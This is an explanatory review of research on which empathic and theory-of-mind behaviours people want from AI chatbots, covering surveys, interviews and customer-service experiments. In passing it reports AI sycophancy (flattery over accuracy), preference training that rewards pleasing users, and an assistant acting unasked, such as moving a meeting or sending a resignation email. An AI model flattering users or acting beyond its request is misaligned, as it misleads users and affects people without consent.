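# Which empathic and theory-of-mind behaviours users want from AI, and which cause discomfort or privacy concern

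## What are empathic and theory-of-mind behaviours in an AI, and how are people's reactions measured?

Empathic and theory-of-mind behaviours are an AI application's responses to what a user feels, thinks or wants, beyond the literal request. A chatbot may soften its answer because the user seems upset, say it is sorry, guess what the user meant to ask, or act on a need that nobody mentioned. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction took these terms from the study of people. Users welcome some of these behaviours and find others false, eerie or intrusive. The findings depend a good deal on which behaviour researchers ask about and how they ask.

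Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone believes, wants, intends or feels from what they say and do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) work with seven kinds of mental state: intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions, knowledge, perspectives and non-literal meanings such as sarcasm. They also distinguish theory of mind from the profile behind a recommendation algorithm. A profile predicts lasting tastes from past purchases or browsing, whereas theory of mind concerns passing states, such as frustration with the AI or hesitation over a purchase. Some scholars dispute the definition of theory of mind as inference, arguing that people mostly understand each other directly, by taking part in an exchange, without guessing at hidden states. Much AI research nevertheless uses this definition.

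Empathy overlaps with theory of mind. Cognitive empathy means recognising and understanding another person's thoughts or feelings, and Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes theory of mind as one of its supports. Affective empathy means sharing those feelings. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, add motivational empathy, which is concern for the other person and a wish to act on it. They also point out that lay people use the word "empathy" far more loosely than academics do, so two respondents who both ask for it may want different things.

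All these words describe behaviour when applied to an AI. An AI displays affective empathy when its language presents it as sharing the user's feelings; whether it feels anything is an open question. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of activity inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions, and found that strengthening them changed the model's behaviour. A pattern linked to the word "loving" became active when a user wrote that everything was terrible. The paper adds that these findings do not show whether a language model feels anything.

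Tests of theory of mind call for the same caution. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that this older OpenAI model came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which players score by anticipating an opponent. The newer GPT-5 adapted to opponents of varying sophistication better than the human participants did, but the researchers warn that identical choices may come from different reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what someone thinks or will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction). This distinction matters more to users, who can react to a prediction only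 if the system states it or acts on it. The older GPT-4 could state that taking turns would solve a coordination game, yet it did not take turns when it played.

Hernandez, Suh and colleagues (2023) make a similar division for emotions in *Affective Conversational Agents*, a survey of 745 employees of one technology company. They separate perceiving emotion, responding to it and simulating it.

- Perceiving means detecting the excitement from tone, word choice and context. This can stay silent; in words it might be "You sound excited."
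- Responding means adapting to the emotion: "Congratulations on the amazing results!"
- Simulating means expressing an emotion as the AI's own: "Your success brings me joy too!"

Hernandez and colleagues classify all three as "affective empathy". Their use of the term is broader than the psychological one, because a system can detect excitement or congratulate someone without saying it shares the feeling.

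### One request and seven ways to react

In an invented example, a user types to an office assistant, "just fix the formula, I've been at this since six". The user has made one request and stated two facts, that the formula is broken and that they started at six. Any further conclusion about the user is an inference, because the user did not state it. Besides fixing the formula, the assistant might do any of the following.

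| What the assistant does | Ability | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the strain and says nothing | Perceiving emotion (cognitive empathy) | The wording, and ideally the time of day |
| Answers more briefly than usual | Responding to emotion | The same, plus a guess that a strained user wants brevity |
| Says "you sound exhausted" | Perceiving emotion, and voicing the result | The wording and the time of day |
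| Says "I feel bad for you" | Simulating emotion (affective empathy, in language) | The wording alone |
| Asks whether the user's manager is causing trouble | Theory of mind, reaching past the message to a cause | General knowledge of offices, or earlier messages about the manager |
| Reschedules the user's next meeting unasked | Theory of mind, then proactive behaviour | The calendar, the power to change it, and a guess about what the user would want |
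| Raises the matter again next week | Memory | A stored record of today's message |

Proactive behaviour is speaking or acting without being asked, based on what the system predicts the user will want. Memory is information from earlier conversations that a system stores and reuses. It can include what a user actually said, while inference goes beyond that. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) is built on this difference.

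Reactions that express more emotion do not necessarily require more information about the user. "I feel bad for you" requires no more data than silent noticing does, so a user who dislikes the sentence is probably objecting to its sincerity. The question about the manager contains hardly any emotional language but asks for much more information about the user's life. Errors also differ in their consequences. Without a clock, the assistant cannot tell whether "since six" means three hours or fifteen. If it wrongly keeps the answer short, the user can ask a follow-up question, but if it wrongly moves a meeting, it affects other people. Street gives a more serious example, in which an assistant mistakes a user's frustration with a boss for a wish to send a resignation email.

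The assistant could also mirror the user by repeating their tone ("ugh, since six, what a slog"). Telling the user that anyone would be fed up by now would be validation, which means telling people that their feelings or views make sense. Praising a badly designed spreadsheet to cheer the user up would be sycophancy, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy or the user's interests.

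The phrase "since six" is also a small self-disclosure, meaning that it reveals personal information about the speaker. Under the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Telling an assistant about a long day while asking for help fits those norms, but the assistant would violate them if it reported signs of exhaustion to the user's employer.

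### Minds in machines, and machines that read minds

"I feel bad for you" can make the user wonder whether the machine has feelings, while the guess about the manager raises a worry about how much the machine knows about the user. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) noted in *Mind-Reading Machines* that researchers had studied the first reaction extensively but the second very little. Their experiments focused on the second, using descriptions of robots that detect people's thoughts or emotions. Findings about how people react to machines that seem to have minds may not apply to machines that read people's minds.

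Both lines of research rely on two concepts, agency and experience, which describe minds as people perceive them. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) defines agency as the capacity to act, plan and exert self-control, and experience as the capacity to feel and sense. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US participants to each rate 13 of 26 entities on agency (how far they can make plans and exercise self-control) and experience (how far they can feel pain and pleasure). Participants judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, so people are likely to doubt an assistant that says it feels bad for them.

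Much of this work builds on the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He suggested that people like robots better as they become more human, up to a point just short of full likeness, where liking turns into unease. Gray and Wegner traced that unease to perceived experience. In their experiment, which had only 45 participants, people were unsettled by a computer that supposedly felt fear and hunger but not by one that planned ahead. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found that, on average, sentience changed reactions to AI more than autonomy did. In *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman (2024) describe an "uncanny valley of mind", in which a machine's apparent intelligence or emotion causes the same discomfort as a nearly human face.

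### How researchers measure reactions

Eeriness in these studies means feeling uneasy, unnerved or creeped out. Participants usually rate how strongly they feel each of the three, and researchers average the ratings. Gray and Wegner chose these words over "uncanny" because they are more common and less ambiguous. Gray and Wegner used a scale from 1 to 5, while Grundke and colleagues used one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), so the means from the two studies are not directly comparable.

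The effect size d measures how far apart two groups are. It is the difference between the group means divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. In Grundke and colleagues' first experiment, the mean eeriness rating was 4.01 for the thought-detecting robot and 3.37 for the emotion-detecting robot. With a spread of about 1.8 points, d is 0.35. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that a random person who rated the thought-detecting robot would give a higher rating than a random person who rated the emotion-detecting robot about 60 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The higher mean was only at the midpoint of the scale, which suggests only moderate unease.

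Researchers need different methods to measure what people say they want, how they react when they encounter it, and whether they notice a privacy risk. Stated-preference surveys measure the first by asking respondents which behaviours they would like. These surveys can cover many applications; Hernandez and colleagues asked about 32. But people are poor judges of things they have barely tried, and more than half of the 745 respondents had used conversational agents for less than six months. The questionnaire also presented two of the three skills as things future agents could do. More than half of the respondents worked in software development, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

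In a vignette experiment, people react to a written description of a system instead of using it. Researchers randomly assign them to versions that differ in one feature, which makes this a good method for finding out what causes a reaction. But the descriptions are thin, and readers skim them. In Grundke and colleagues' first experiment, participants spent an average of 43 seconds on the page about the robot, and the researchers had to exclude 39 people who later confused the thought detector with the emotion detector. In the second experiment, which put the key passages in bold, 17 people made that mistake. A description of an imaginary robot also cannot reproduce habit or the relief of getting a task finished.

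Choice experiments measure reactions by having people make decisions. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) offered participants two decks of cards, one marked "HUMAN" and one "AI". Participants imagined themselves in a situation such as a father's sudden death, picked a deck, received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. People can choose human empathy more often yet rate AI empathy higher because the choice reflects what they expect before seeing the reply, while the rating reflects what the reply was like. However, participants rated only replies from the source they had picked, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect who picks AI, and when. Three of the four studies also used imagined situations, and only the last used participants' own.

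Pairwise preference data come from people who compare two replies and mark the better one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used a similar method in four experiments, in which 556 participants compared AI and human replies to accounts of personal experiences. The participants were outsiders, and a person in distress may judge the same reply differently. Developers also train models on human preferences, and Street warns that this may reward whatever pleases users in the moment, including agreement with views that work against their longer-term goals. A preference for a whole reply also doesn't show whether people chose it for its warmth, length or accuracy.

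Interviews are better for learning why people react as they do and what those reactions mean to them. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US users who had all perceived empathy from a chatbot, so they were less likely to speculate about something they had never experienced. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, to avoid steering participants. No new insights appeared after the seventeenth interview. A sample this small cannot show how common a view is, and the study excluded people who had never perceived a chatbot as empathic.

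Privacy is the hardest of the three to study, because users rarely see what a system could conclude about them. Monteiro and colleagues built software that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people, then showed them the 215 resulting inferences with the messages behind each one. Participants could therefore judge claims about their actual lives, which vignettes don't allow. However, the sample was small and included only people willing to share their chats. The inferences came from the researchers' software, which prioritised those it scored as sensitive, so they are evidence of what a system could conclude, not of what ChatGPT had concluded. The main limitation is that the study showed people inferences that normally stay hidden. It can measure how people judge an inference once they see it, but not whether they would have suspected it on their own.

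## Which emotional skills do people say they want, for which tasks, and how much do they differ?

Most survey respondents want an AI to notice how they feel and adapt to it, at least for some tasks, but only about a third want it to express feelings of its own. Respondents want emotional skill most when the AI helps them write to other people, supports them emotionally or works with them on something creative, and least when it writes code or analyses data. The survey that covers the most tasks dates from 2023, when chatbots were new to most of its respondents. Evidence published in 2025 and 2026 supports the difference between tasks, but also suggests that far fewer people mention emotional skills when they aren't listed as options, and that those who do often disagree.

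### Noticing, adapting and expressing

Hernandez and colleagues emailed their survey to randomly selected staff at the technology company, and the 745 people who responded were not paid. For each of the 32 applications, from coding to crisis support, respondents marked which of the three skills (perceiving, responding to and simulating emotion) they would like an AI agent to have.

On average across the 32 applications, 66% of respondents wanted the AI to perceive emotions, 62% wanted it to respond to them and 35% wanted it to simulate them. Hernandez and colleagues describe the share who wanted simulation as approximately half, but their figure of 35.47% is close to a third. The percentages varied considerably between applications, with a spread of about 12 percentage points around each average.

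The gap between perceiving and responding is only four points, which suggests that few people want an AI that detects their feelings but doesn't respond to them. However, averages cannot show whether the same people chose both skills. The shares of people choosing each skill were nearly identical for personal emails, coaching, crisis support and companionship.

Simulated emotion was much less popular. Going by the averages, about six in ten respondents would welcome an answer adapted to the strain of the tired office worker with the broken formula, but fewer than four in ten would want to read "I feel bad for you". Both shares would probably be lower for a spreadsheet task like this one. In written comments, some respondents expected simulated feelings to make an AI more engaging and relatable. Others expected to find them disingenuous, or feared that an AI would exploit people's emotional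 vulnerabilities. Respondents who raised concerns about authenticity chose simulation less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.19).

Hernandez and colleagues asked respondents to think of the application where emotional skill made most sense to them, and to choose the signals they would happily share for it. Significantly more people chose text and voice than facial expressions, body language or physiological signals. Respondents also preferred typing and speaking to face-to-face interaction, and computers and phones to smartwatches and earphones. The survey did not cover the reasons. Privacy may be one, but people already give chatbots text and voice, so habit could explain much of the preference. Whatever the reason, the 66% who want emotions perceived would not necessarily all turn on a camera.

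### Writing to people and writing code

The next figures count everyone who wanted at least one of the three skills for a given task, so they are higher than the averages for single skills.

| Application or category | Share wanting at least one emotional skill |
|---|---|
| Emotional support and mental health (category) | 84.5% |
| Writing personalised emails and replies | 84% |
| Creativity and content generation (category) | 80.8% |
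| Productivity and time management (category) | 63% |
| Data analysis and research (category) | 59.5% |
| Making coding faster and more accurate | about 50% |

For half of the 32 applications, around 80% of respondents wanted some emotional skill. Customer service, coaching and emails were near the top. Coding assistants were at the bottom, but about half of the respondents, a largely technical workforce, still wanted an emotional skill in them.

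Some of the high figures are ambiguous. Hernandez and colleagues defined the skills in terms of the user's emotions, but people who wanted emotional skill in an email assistant may well have been thinking of how the recipient would feel. Simulation was comparatively popular for creative work, but in a story the simulated grief or joy can belong to a character. Support for simulation in creative writing is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants the AI to profess feelings of its own.

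### How far individuals differ

To compare people instead of tasks, Hernandez and colleagues gave each respondent a Preference for Affective Conversations score, or PAC. It is the percentage of applications for which that person wanted at least one emotional skill:

PAC = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₃₂) ÷ 32 × 100%

For each application, I equals 1 if the person chose at least one of the three skills and 0 if they chose none. Someone who chose at least one skill for 24 of the 32 applications scores 24 ÷ 32 × 100 = 75%.

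The score measures how many applications a person wants emotional skill in, but not how much skill or which kind. Suppose one respondent wants only silent detection in those 24 applications, and another wants detection, adaptation and simulated feelings in all 24. The first has made 24 of 96 possible choices and the second 72, yet both score 75%. Two people could also get the same score if one left out coding and the other left out emotional support. A developer therefore could not tell from the score alone whether a user wanted the assistant to simulate feelings.

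Around 30 people (4%) wanted no emotional skill in any application, and around 220 (30%) wanted at least one in every application. Those 220 count towards every percentage in the table, which makes the differences between tasks look smaller than they are for everyone else. The remaining 495 or so people wanted emotional skill for some tasks but not for others. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 31% of them wanted it for coding and about 82% for emails, a wider gap than the overall range of 50% to 84%. Some of the 220 may have marked something on every row just to get through a long form.

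Personality explained little of this variation. The clearest link was with cognitive reappraisal, which means changing how one thinks about a situation to feel differently about it. People who scored one standard deviation higher on reappraisal scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher on PAC. Extroversion and conscientiousness had slightly smaller positive links. Agreeableness had a positive link and difficulty identifying one's own feelings had a negative one, but neither was statistically significant. Effects this small would be little use for predicting what a particular user wants, and asking the user would work better.

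### Why emotional support was both a favourite and a worst case

Hernandez and colleagues also asked each respondent to describe an ideal and a worst application for an emotionally skilled AI, then sorted the answers into themes. The most common ideal uses were mental health and emotional support (27.7%), healthcare and wellness (21.9%), customer service (20.7%) and coaching and parenting (20.1%). Content creation and language teaching or translation came to 10.7%, and personal assistants and productivity to 9.3%.

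Respondents most often named tasks that call for objectivity, such as coding, data analysis and research, as the worst uses for emotional capabilities (32.5%). Emotional support and healthcare came second (18.6%), followed by situations that call for authentic emotion and human contact (17.2%). Smaller groups named the privacy and security of emotional data (7.5%) or marketing and customer service, where they feared manipulation (5.8%). Another 5.5% opposed emotional capabilities altogether.

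Emotional support is therefore near the top of both lists, but the objections to it have little to do with the objection to emotion in coding. A coding assistant that talks about feelings wastes the user's time, whereas a support chatbot that misreads a person in crisis could do serious harm. Some people also believe that comfort is worth having only from another human. The same respondent could want a chatbot's company on a lonely evening but not its counselling in an emergency. Respondents who described loneliness, isolation and difficult periods of life as good uses were thinking of cases like the lonely evening.

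This also limits what the 84.5% for emotional support can show. Respondents could choose a skill or leave it blank, and a blank might mean indifference or strong opposition. The figure counts people who see some value in the skill but does not measure what conditions they would attach to it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in customer service, where an assistant that notices frustration can use it to solve the customer's problem or to time a sales offer.

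The sample was also unusual. It included many software developers and newcomers to chatbots, about 70% of respondents were male, and only 18% used conversational agents several times a week or more. These biases may skew the results in different directions. Technology workers are probably keener on AI than most people, but programmers may also care less about warmth from a tool. The ranking of tasks probably generalizes better than the exact percentages.

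### Asking again before a real conversation

The 2023 respondents were mostly imagining future agents. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a team that included several of the same researchers, looked at people who were actually using chatbots. It analysed 695 conversations that 109 employees of a large technology company had with chatbots over about four weeks. Each participant used one of four systems, all built on models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). Immediately before each conversation, participants picked a topic and rated the empathy they wanted for it as minimal (1), moderate (2) or high (3).

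They wanted more empathy for personal problems than for information tasks such as writing or learning a skill, by about 0.68 points on that three-point scale. For problems at work, such as a career decision, the difference was about 0.41 points. This matches the 2023 pattern, but with people's own problems instead of hypothetical applications. It also shows that the empathy people want at work depends on the task, and someone struggling with a boss wants more than someone who wants a report summarised. Most of the chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted little empathy when they were looking for information or finishing a work task.

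Participants in a study about empathy labelled the chatbot's replies one by one and judged empathy relevant to only 46% of them.

Participants also ranked seven aspects of empathy by importance. They most often put cognitive understanding first, meaning that the chatbot understands the user's perspective, goals and intentions. Responding appropriately and recognising emotions followed, almost level with each other. (The published counts add up to more first places than there were participants, so only the order is safe to use.) One participant remarked that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another began the study thinking of empathy as sympathetic phrases. By the end they wanted more empathy than before, but now took it to mean a chatbot that adapts its answers and formatting, and asks questions, validates feelings or gives advice at the right times. Respondents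 in 2023 had only short definitions and examples to go on, so they may have pictured the sympathetic phrases.

People who scored one point higher on the seven-point reappraisal scale wanted about 0.11 points more empathy for information tasks. For personal and work problems, the difference was close to zero (about −0.04 and −0.05 after adding the published coefficients). This suggests that good reappraisers differ from others mainly in wanting some empathy for routine tasks too, which would fit the 2023 survey, where they wanted emotional skill across more applications. Suh and colleagues instead interpret the result as a wish for less empathy in difficult situations.

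People who said beforehand that they wanted high empathy did not rate the chatbot's empathy noticeably higher or lower afterwards, after controlling for other factors. A single reply that they rated as poor had a much larger effect. So people's stated wishes seem to show reasonably well when they want empathy, but are a poor predictor of whether a given chatbot will satisfy them. Testing whether emotional skill improves a service requires experiments within single applications.

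### What people ask for in their own words

A list of skills reminds people of things they might not otherwise have requested. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, avoided this by analysing open answers from PRISM, a dataset published in 2024. For PRISM, 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The instructions they received mentioned personality traits and unwanted behaviours but did not suggest any particular ones.

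Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. About 23% asked for an AI that was friendly, kind or supportive, a broad category that includes people who simply wrote "helpful" as well as those who wanted emotional support, empathy or a virtual friend. Another 22% asked for politeness. These shares are much lower than the 66% who, in 2023, wanted AI to perceive emotions, but the results are compatible. Answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote what was on their minds, and someone who left out empathy may still want it or may take it for granted because chatbots already offer it.

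Opinions on a humanlike manner were more divided. About 15% of respondents brought it up. Of those, 57% wanted it (roughly 9% of all respondents), 33% rejected it (roughly 5%) and 10% had mixed feelings. Supporters mostly wanted natural conversation, humour or warmth, or an AI that did not sound like a robot. A few wanted it even though they knew the feeling would be fake, including one who wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, worried that it would replace human relationships or called the idea "very creepy". Only 60 people (4%) mentioned whether an AI should try to build a relationship with the user. Of these, 43 were in favour and 15 against.

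Many respondents also attached conditions, which a yes-or-no question would miss. One wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Most surveys would count that person as an opponent of humanlike AI, but the request is for an AI that doesn't sound human by default. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that developers lose such conditions when they train a model on averaged comparisons between pairs of replies.

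The percentages depend on how a reader sorts short, often vague answers. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, and friendliness was one of the categories on which they differed most, so the 23% is best treated as a rough estimate.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports on a much larger set of open answers. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people took part. Claude also sorted the answers. Asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, 13.7% gave answers that Anthropic classed mainly as personal transformation, which covers growth, well-being and companionship. Within that group, about a fifth wanted mental health support (about 3% of all participants) and 5% wanted romantic connection (about 0.7% of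 all participants). The most common category was professional excellence, at 18.8%.

More people mentioned emotional support during the interview than named it as their main wish. About 16% described it as a benefit, most of them from experience. About 12% described emotional dependence on AI as a harm, and fewer than half of those had seen it happen. Since only 22% raised either subject, about 6% must have raised both. If the two views were unrelated, only about 2% would have raised both (16% of 12%), so people who value emotional support from an AI are more likely than other participants to worry about depending on it. One graduate student had begun telling Claude things they could not tell their partner, and said it "felt like I was having an emotional affair". Another 10.8% of participants worried about sycophancy.

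The interviews go further than the two lists from 2023, in which emotional support could have been one person's ideal and another's nightmare. The same person often expressed both hope and worry, and the worry was largely about what would happen if the AI did the job well. However, the participants were all Claude users who had time for an interview, the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. The overlap between hope and worry is therefore more informative than the exact share of people who expressed either.

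### Culture, gender, age and neurodivergence

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries between August and October 2024. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer an AI that was more or much more humanlike than the one they had just used. This preference was stronger in countries more culturally distant from the US, but the trend is suggestive at best because the study covered only ten countries, most with only 100 participants.

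People who want a more humanlike chatbot may not want a more emotional one. When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its understanding of their perspective and 23% its speed. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, although 78% had rated the chatbot as empathetic when asked directly. Many of the 76% may have wanted a chatbot that understood them better, which is closer to cognitive than to affective empathy.

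A second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, found that reactions to humanlike chatbots differed between countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's presentation (including a human name and emoji, an informal tone and uneven reply times) separately from its sociability (empathy, warmth and follow-up questions). In Brazil, humanlike versions increased people's willingness to use the AI again, their trust in it and their sense of it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell in the version with a humanlike presentation but no extra warmth. The drop in Japan is therefore evidence against humanlike presentation, and it doesn't show that Japanese users reject empathy. Each version had about 100 participants per country, and the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about individual countries.

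In the Claude interviews, participants in East Asia named personal transformation as their main wish more often than those in any other region (19%). This is compatible with the Japanese result, because a person can want help with their well-being without wanting a chatbot that acts like a friend. East Asia also includes several countries, and Claude's users there are probably not typical of the population. Among the PRISM respondents who mentioned humanlike behaviour, people from German-speaking Europe were less favourable towards it than others, but again the numbers were small.

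Gender made a clearer difference in PRISM. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness or support, and about 6 points less likely to ask for politeness. People with graduate or professional degrees were about 9 points less likely to ask for friendliness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons without prior hypotheses and caution that the differences might disappear if researchers asked about each trait directly. If the gender difference is real, the mostly male 2023 sample may have understated how many people want warmth from an AI.

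The evidence on age is less consistent. In Suh and colleagues' study, most older age groups wanted more empathy than participants aged 18 to 25, but that group had only eight people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no clear relation between adults' age and their requests for friendliness.

Younger adolescents may differ from their parents. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations in which a chatbot helps a student whose classmates ignored their ideas. In both, the chatbot acknowledges the student's feelings and gives similar advice. In the relational version it also presents itself as having feelings, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you", while in the transparent version it says that AI does not experience feelings. The main difference between the versions is close to the difference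 between responding to emotion and simulating it.

The adolescents more often preferred the relational version, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent one. On five-point scales, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher than the transparent one for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Simulated feeling, the least popular skill among the technology workers, was part of what appealed to many of these adolescents. Age was not the only difference between the adolescents and their parents, because the parents were choosing a chatbot for their child and might have chosen differently for themselves. About one in ten adolescents did not want to talk to either chatbot.

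Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. Kim and colleagues suggest that they may be at greater risk of relying emotionally on a chatbot. The study cannot confirm this, because participants read two short transcripts and did not use a chatbot over time. Even so, the results show why a high preference score is a poor reason to give someone more simulated affection.

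For neurodivergent users, the evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports that many participants who had difficulty with executive function (planning, focusing and following through on tasks) found AI especially helpful as an outside support for memory and organisation. This is practical help, and the finding doesn't show whether these users want an AI to comment on their emotions. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues measured alexithymia, or difficulty recognising and describing one's own feelings, and found no significant link between the overall score and how much people wanted AI to have emotional skills. That result comes from a questionnaire given to technology workers and cannot replace a study of autistic people or people with ADHD. Kim and colleagues' sample included 15 adolescents with an autism diagnosis, too few for a reliable comparison.

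## Does empathy help when it is tried in customer service, health, teaching and work?

Empathic wording usually makes a chatbot seem warmer, and in routine exchanges it tends to leave people more satisfied. It helps less reliably when a customer is angry, in a hurry or still without a solution. In health advice, it can make a chatbot seem both warmer and less authentic. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare an empathic or human-like system with a plainer one. The studies vary widely in quality, from an analysis of hundreds of thousands of real customer chats to a class project with 30 friends and relatives.

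### Routine requests

Mild friendliness works well when nothing has gone wrong. In three experiments reported in *Emotional artificial intelligence* (Rohden and Espartel, 2026), people read a short exchange with a chatbot and imagined being the customer. Half read plain replies and half read friendlier ones. For example, a parcel-tracking bot either asked for the parcel number straight away or first said "I hope to help you find your package."

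On five-point scales, average satisfaction was 3.97 with the friendlier parcel bot and 3.44 with the plain one (108 participants). For a restaurant booking the averages were 4.35 and 4.05 (185 participants), and for a hotel booking 3.99 and 3.69 (286 participants). Based on the published means and standard deviations, the effect size (Cohen's d) is about 0.7 for the parcel bot and 0.35 for the other two. In the restaurant and hotel experiments, participants also judged the friendlier bot more competent, although both versions made the same booking.

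These participants had no reason to be upset, and the extra sentence added almost no time. The wording was also closer to good manners than to emotional skill. In the hotel exchange, the friendlier bot acknowledged the customer's wedding anniversary by calling the suite "a great choice to celebrate this moment". Some of the gain may therefore have come from showing that the bot had understood the request. Chatbot users in Suh and colleagues' study also ranked understanding first more often than any other aspect of empathy.

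Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée (2025), in *Empathic chatbots*, found more mixed results in three experiments. Empathic chatbots gave customers a stronger sense of dealing with someone (social presence) and made the information seem better, both of which raised satisfaction. But empathy could also make the experience worse, particularly when customers felt short of time.

One plausible reason is that a sympathetic sentence delays the answer. Someone about to miss a train has to read past "I understand how stressful this must be" to find the platform number. A 2024 study by Zaki and Al-Romeedy, summarised in *The feeling skills gap* (Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), fits this explanation. In that study, apologies and similar gestures from an AI made customers more forgiving when they had time and less forgiving when they were in a hurry. However, this result doesn't isolate the delay, because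 hurried customers may simply be more irritable. A better test would keep the sympathy the same and vary only how long it delayed the answer.

### Angry customers and human-like bots

Many customers contact a company because something has gone wrong. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied how angry customers respond to a human-like chatbot. They varied features such as a name, a picture and the use of "I", but not empathy itself, so their evidence on empathy is indirect. However, they tested more thoroughly than most why a human-like chatbot can backfire with these customers.

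The researchers began with 461,689 chat sessions from 2016 and 2017 at a mobile phone company, about 34,600 of which customers had rated. The company's chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a web page listing its likes and dislikes. Because every customer used the same bot, the researchers counted how often customers used its name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Using the name had no clear relation to satisfaction when customers' messages contained no angry words. Among customers who did use angry words, those who used the name were less satisfied. This is only a correlation, and the measure is rough because an angry customer may use the name sarcastically.

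The experiments that followed are stronger evidence. In one, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half read extra details meant to make them angry, such as being put on hold and passed from one employee to another. Participants then used a scripted chatbot that gave the same help but was called either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant". Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Calmer participants rated Jamie slightly higher (3.44 against 3.16), but that difference may be due to chance.

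In a parallel experiment, sad participants clearly preferred Jamie (2.53 against 1.90), so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the penalty. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, makes people look for someone to blame and punish.

Another experiment, with 171 participants, tested whether human-like features lead people to expect too much of a chatbot. Participants rated how effective they expected the chatbot to be, then how effective it had been, on seven-point scales. The shortfall is the first rating minus the second.

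| Chatbot | Expected before | Judged after | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie | 5.50 | 3.88 | 1.62 |
| Automated centre | 4.94 | 4.09 | 0.85 |

Psychologists call this shortfall an expectancy violation. The ratings given afterwards did not differ significantly, so most of the extra disappointment came from the higher expectations that Jamie's name and picture created. Angry participants were also less willing to buy the camera after dealing with Jamie (2.73 versus 3.57 on a seven-point scale).

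If raised expectations cause the harm, it should disappear when the chatbot meets them or when people are led to expect less. In an experiment with 365 participants, who all read the angry scenario, Jamie lowered opinions of the company when the problem stayed open (4.28 against 5.06 out of seven) but not when the chatbot solved it. Crolic and colleagues warned a further group of participants that Jamie was "just a bot" that might not manage complex problems. This group did not expect more of Jamie than of the automated centre, and Jamie did not lower their opinions of the company.

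The explanation is weaker on why anger matters. The chatbots fell short of calm participants' expectations too, and there was no significant evidence that raised expectations affected angry people's purchase plans more than calm people's. The chatbots were also primitive, with drop-down menus and scripted replies. Current models can solve many problems that those chatbots could not, which should reduce the penalty if Crolic and colleagues are right. The penalty may well persist where company policy is the obstacle, since even a very capable chatbot cannot give a refund that the company forbids.

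### Emotion from a machine that isn't supposed to feel

Emotional language can also violate the expectation that machines have no feelings. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2023) studies customer service chatbots that express positive emotion. It proposes that a cheerful message may improve the customer's mood through emotional contagion, but also conflicts with what the customer believes about machines. Elizabeth Han expresses this objection in McGill University's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*: "How can they express emotion when they cannot feel the emotion?"

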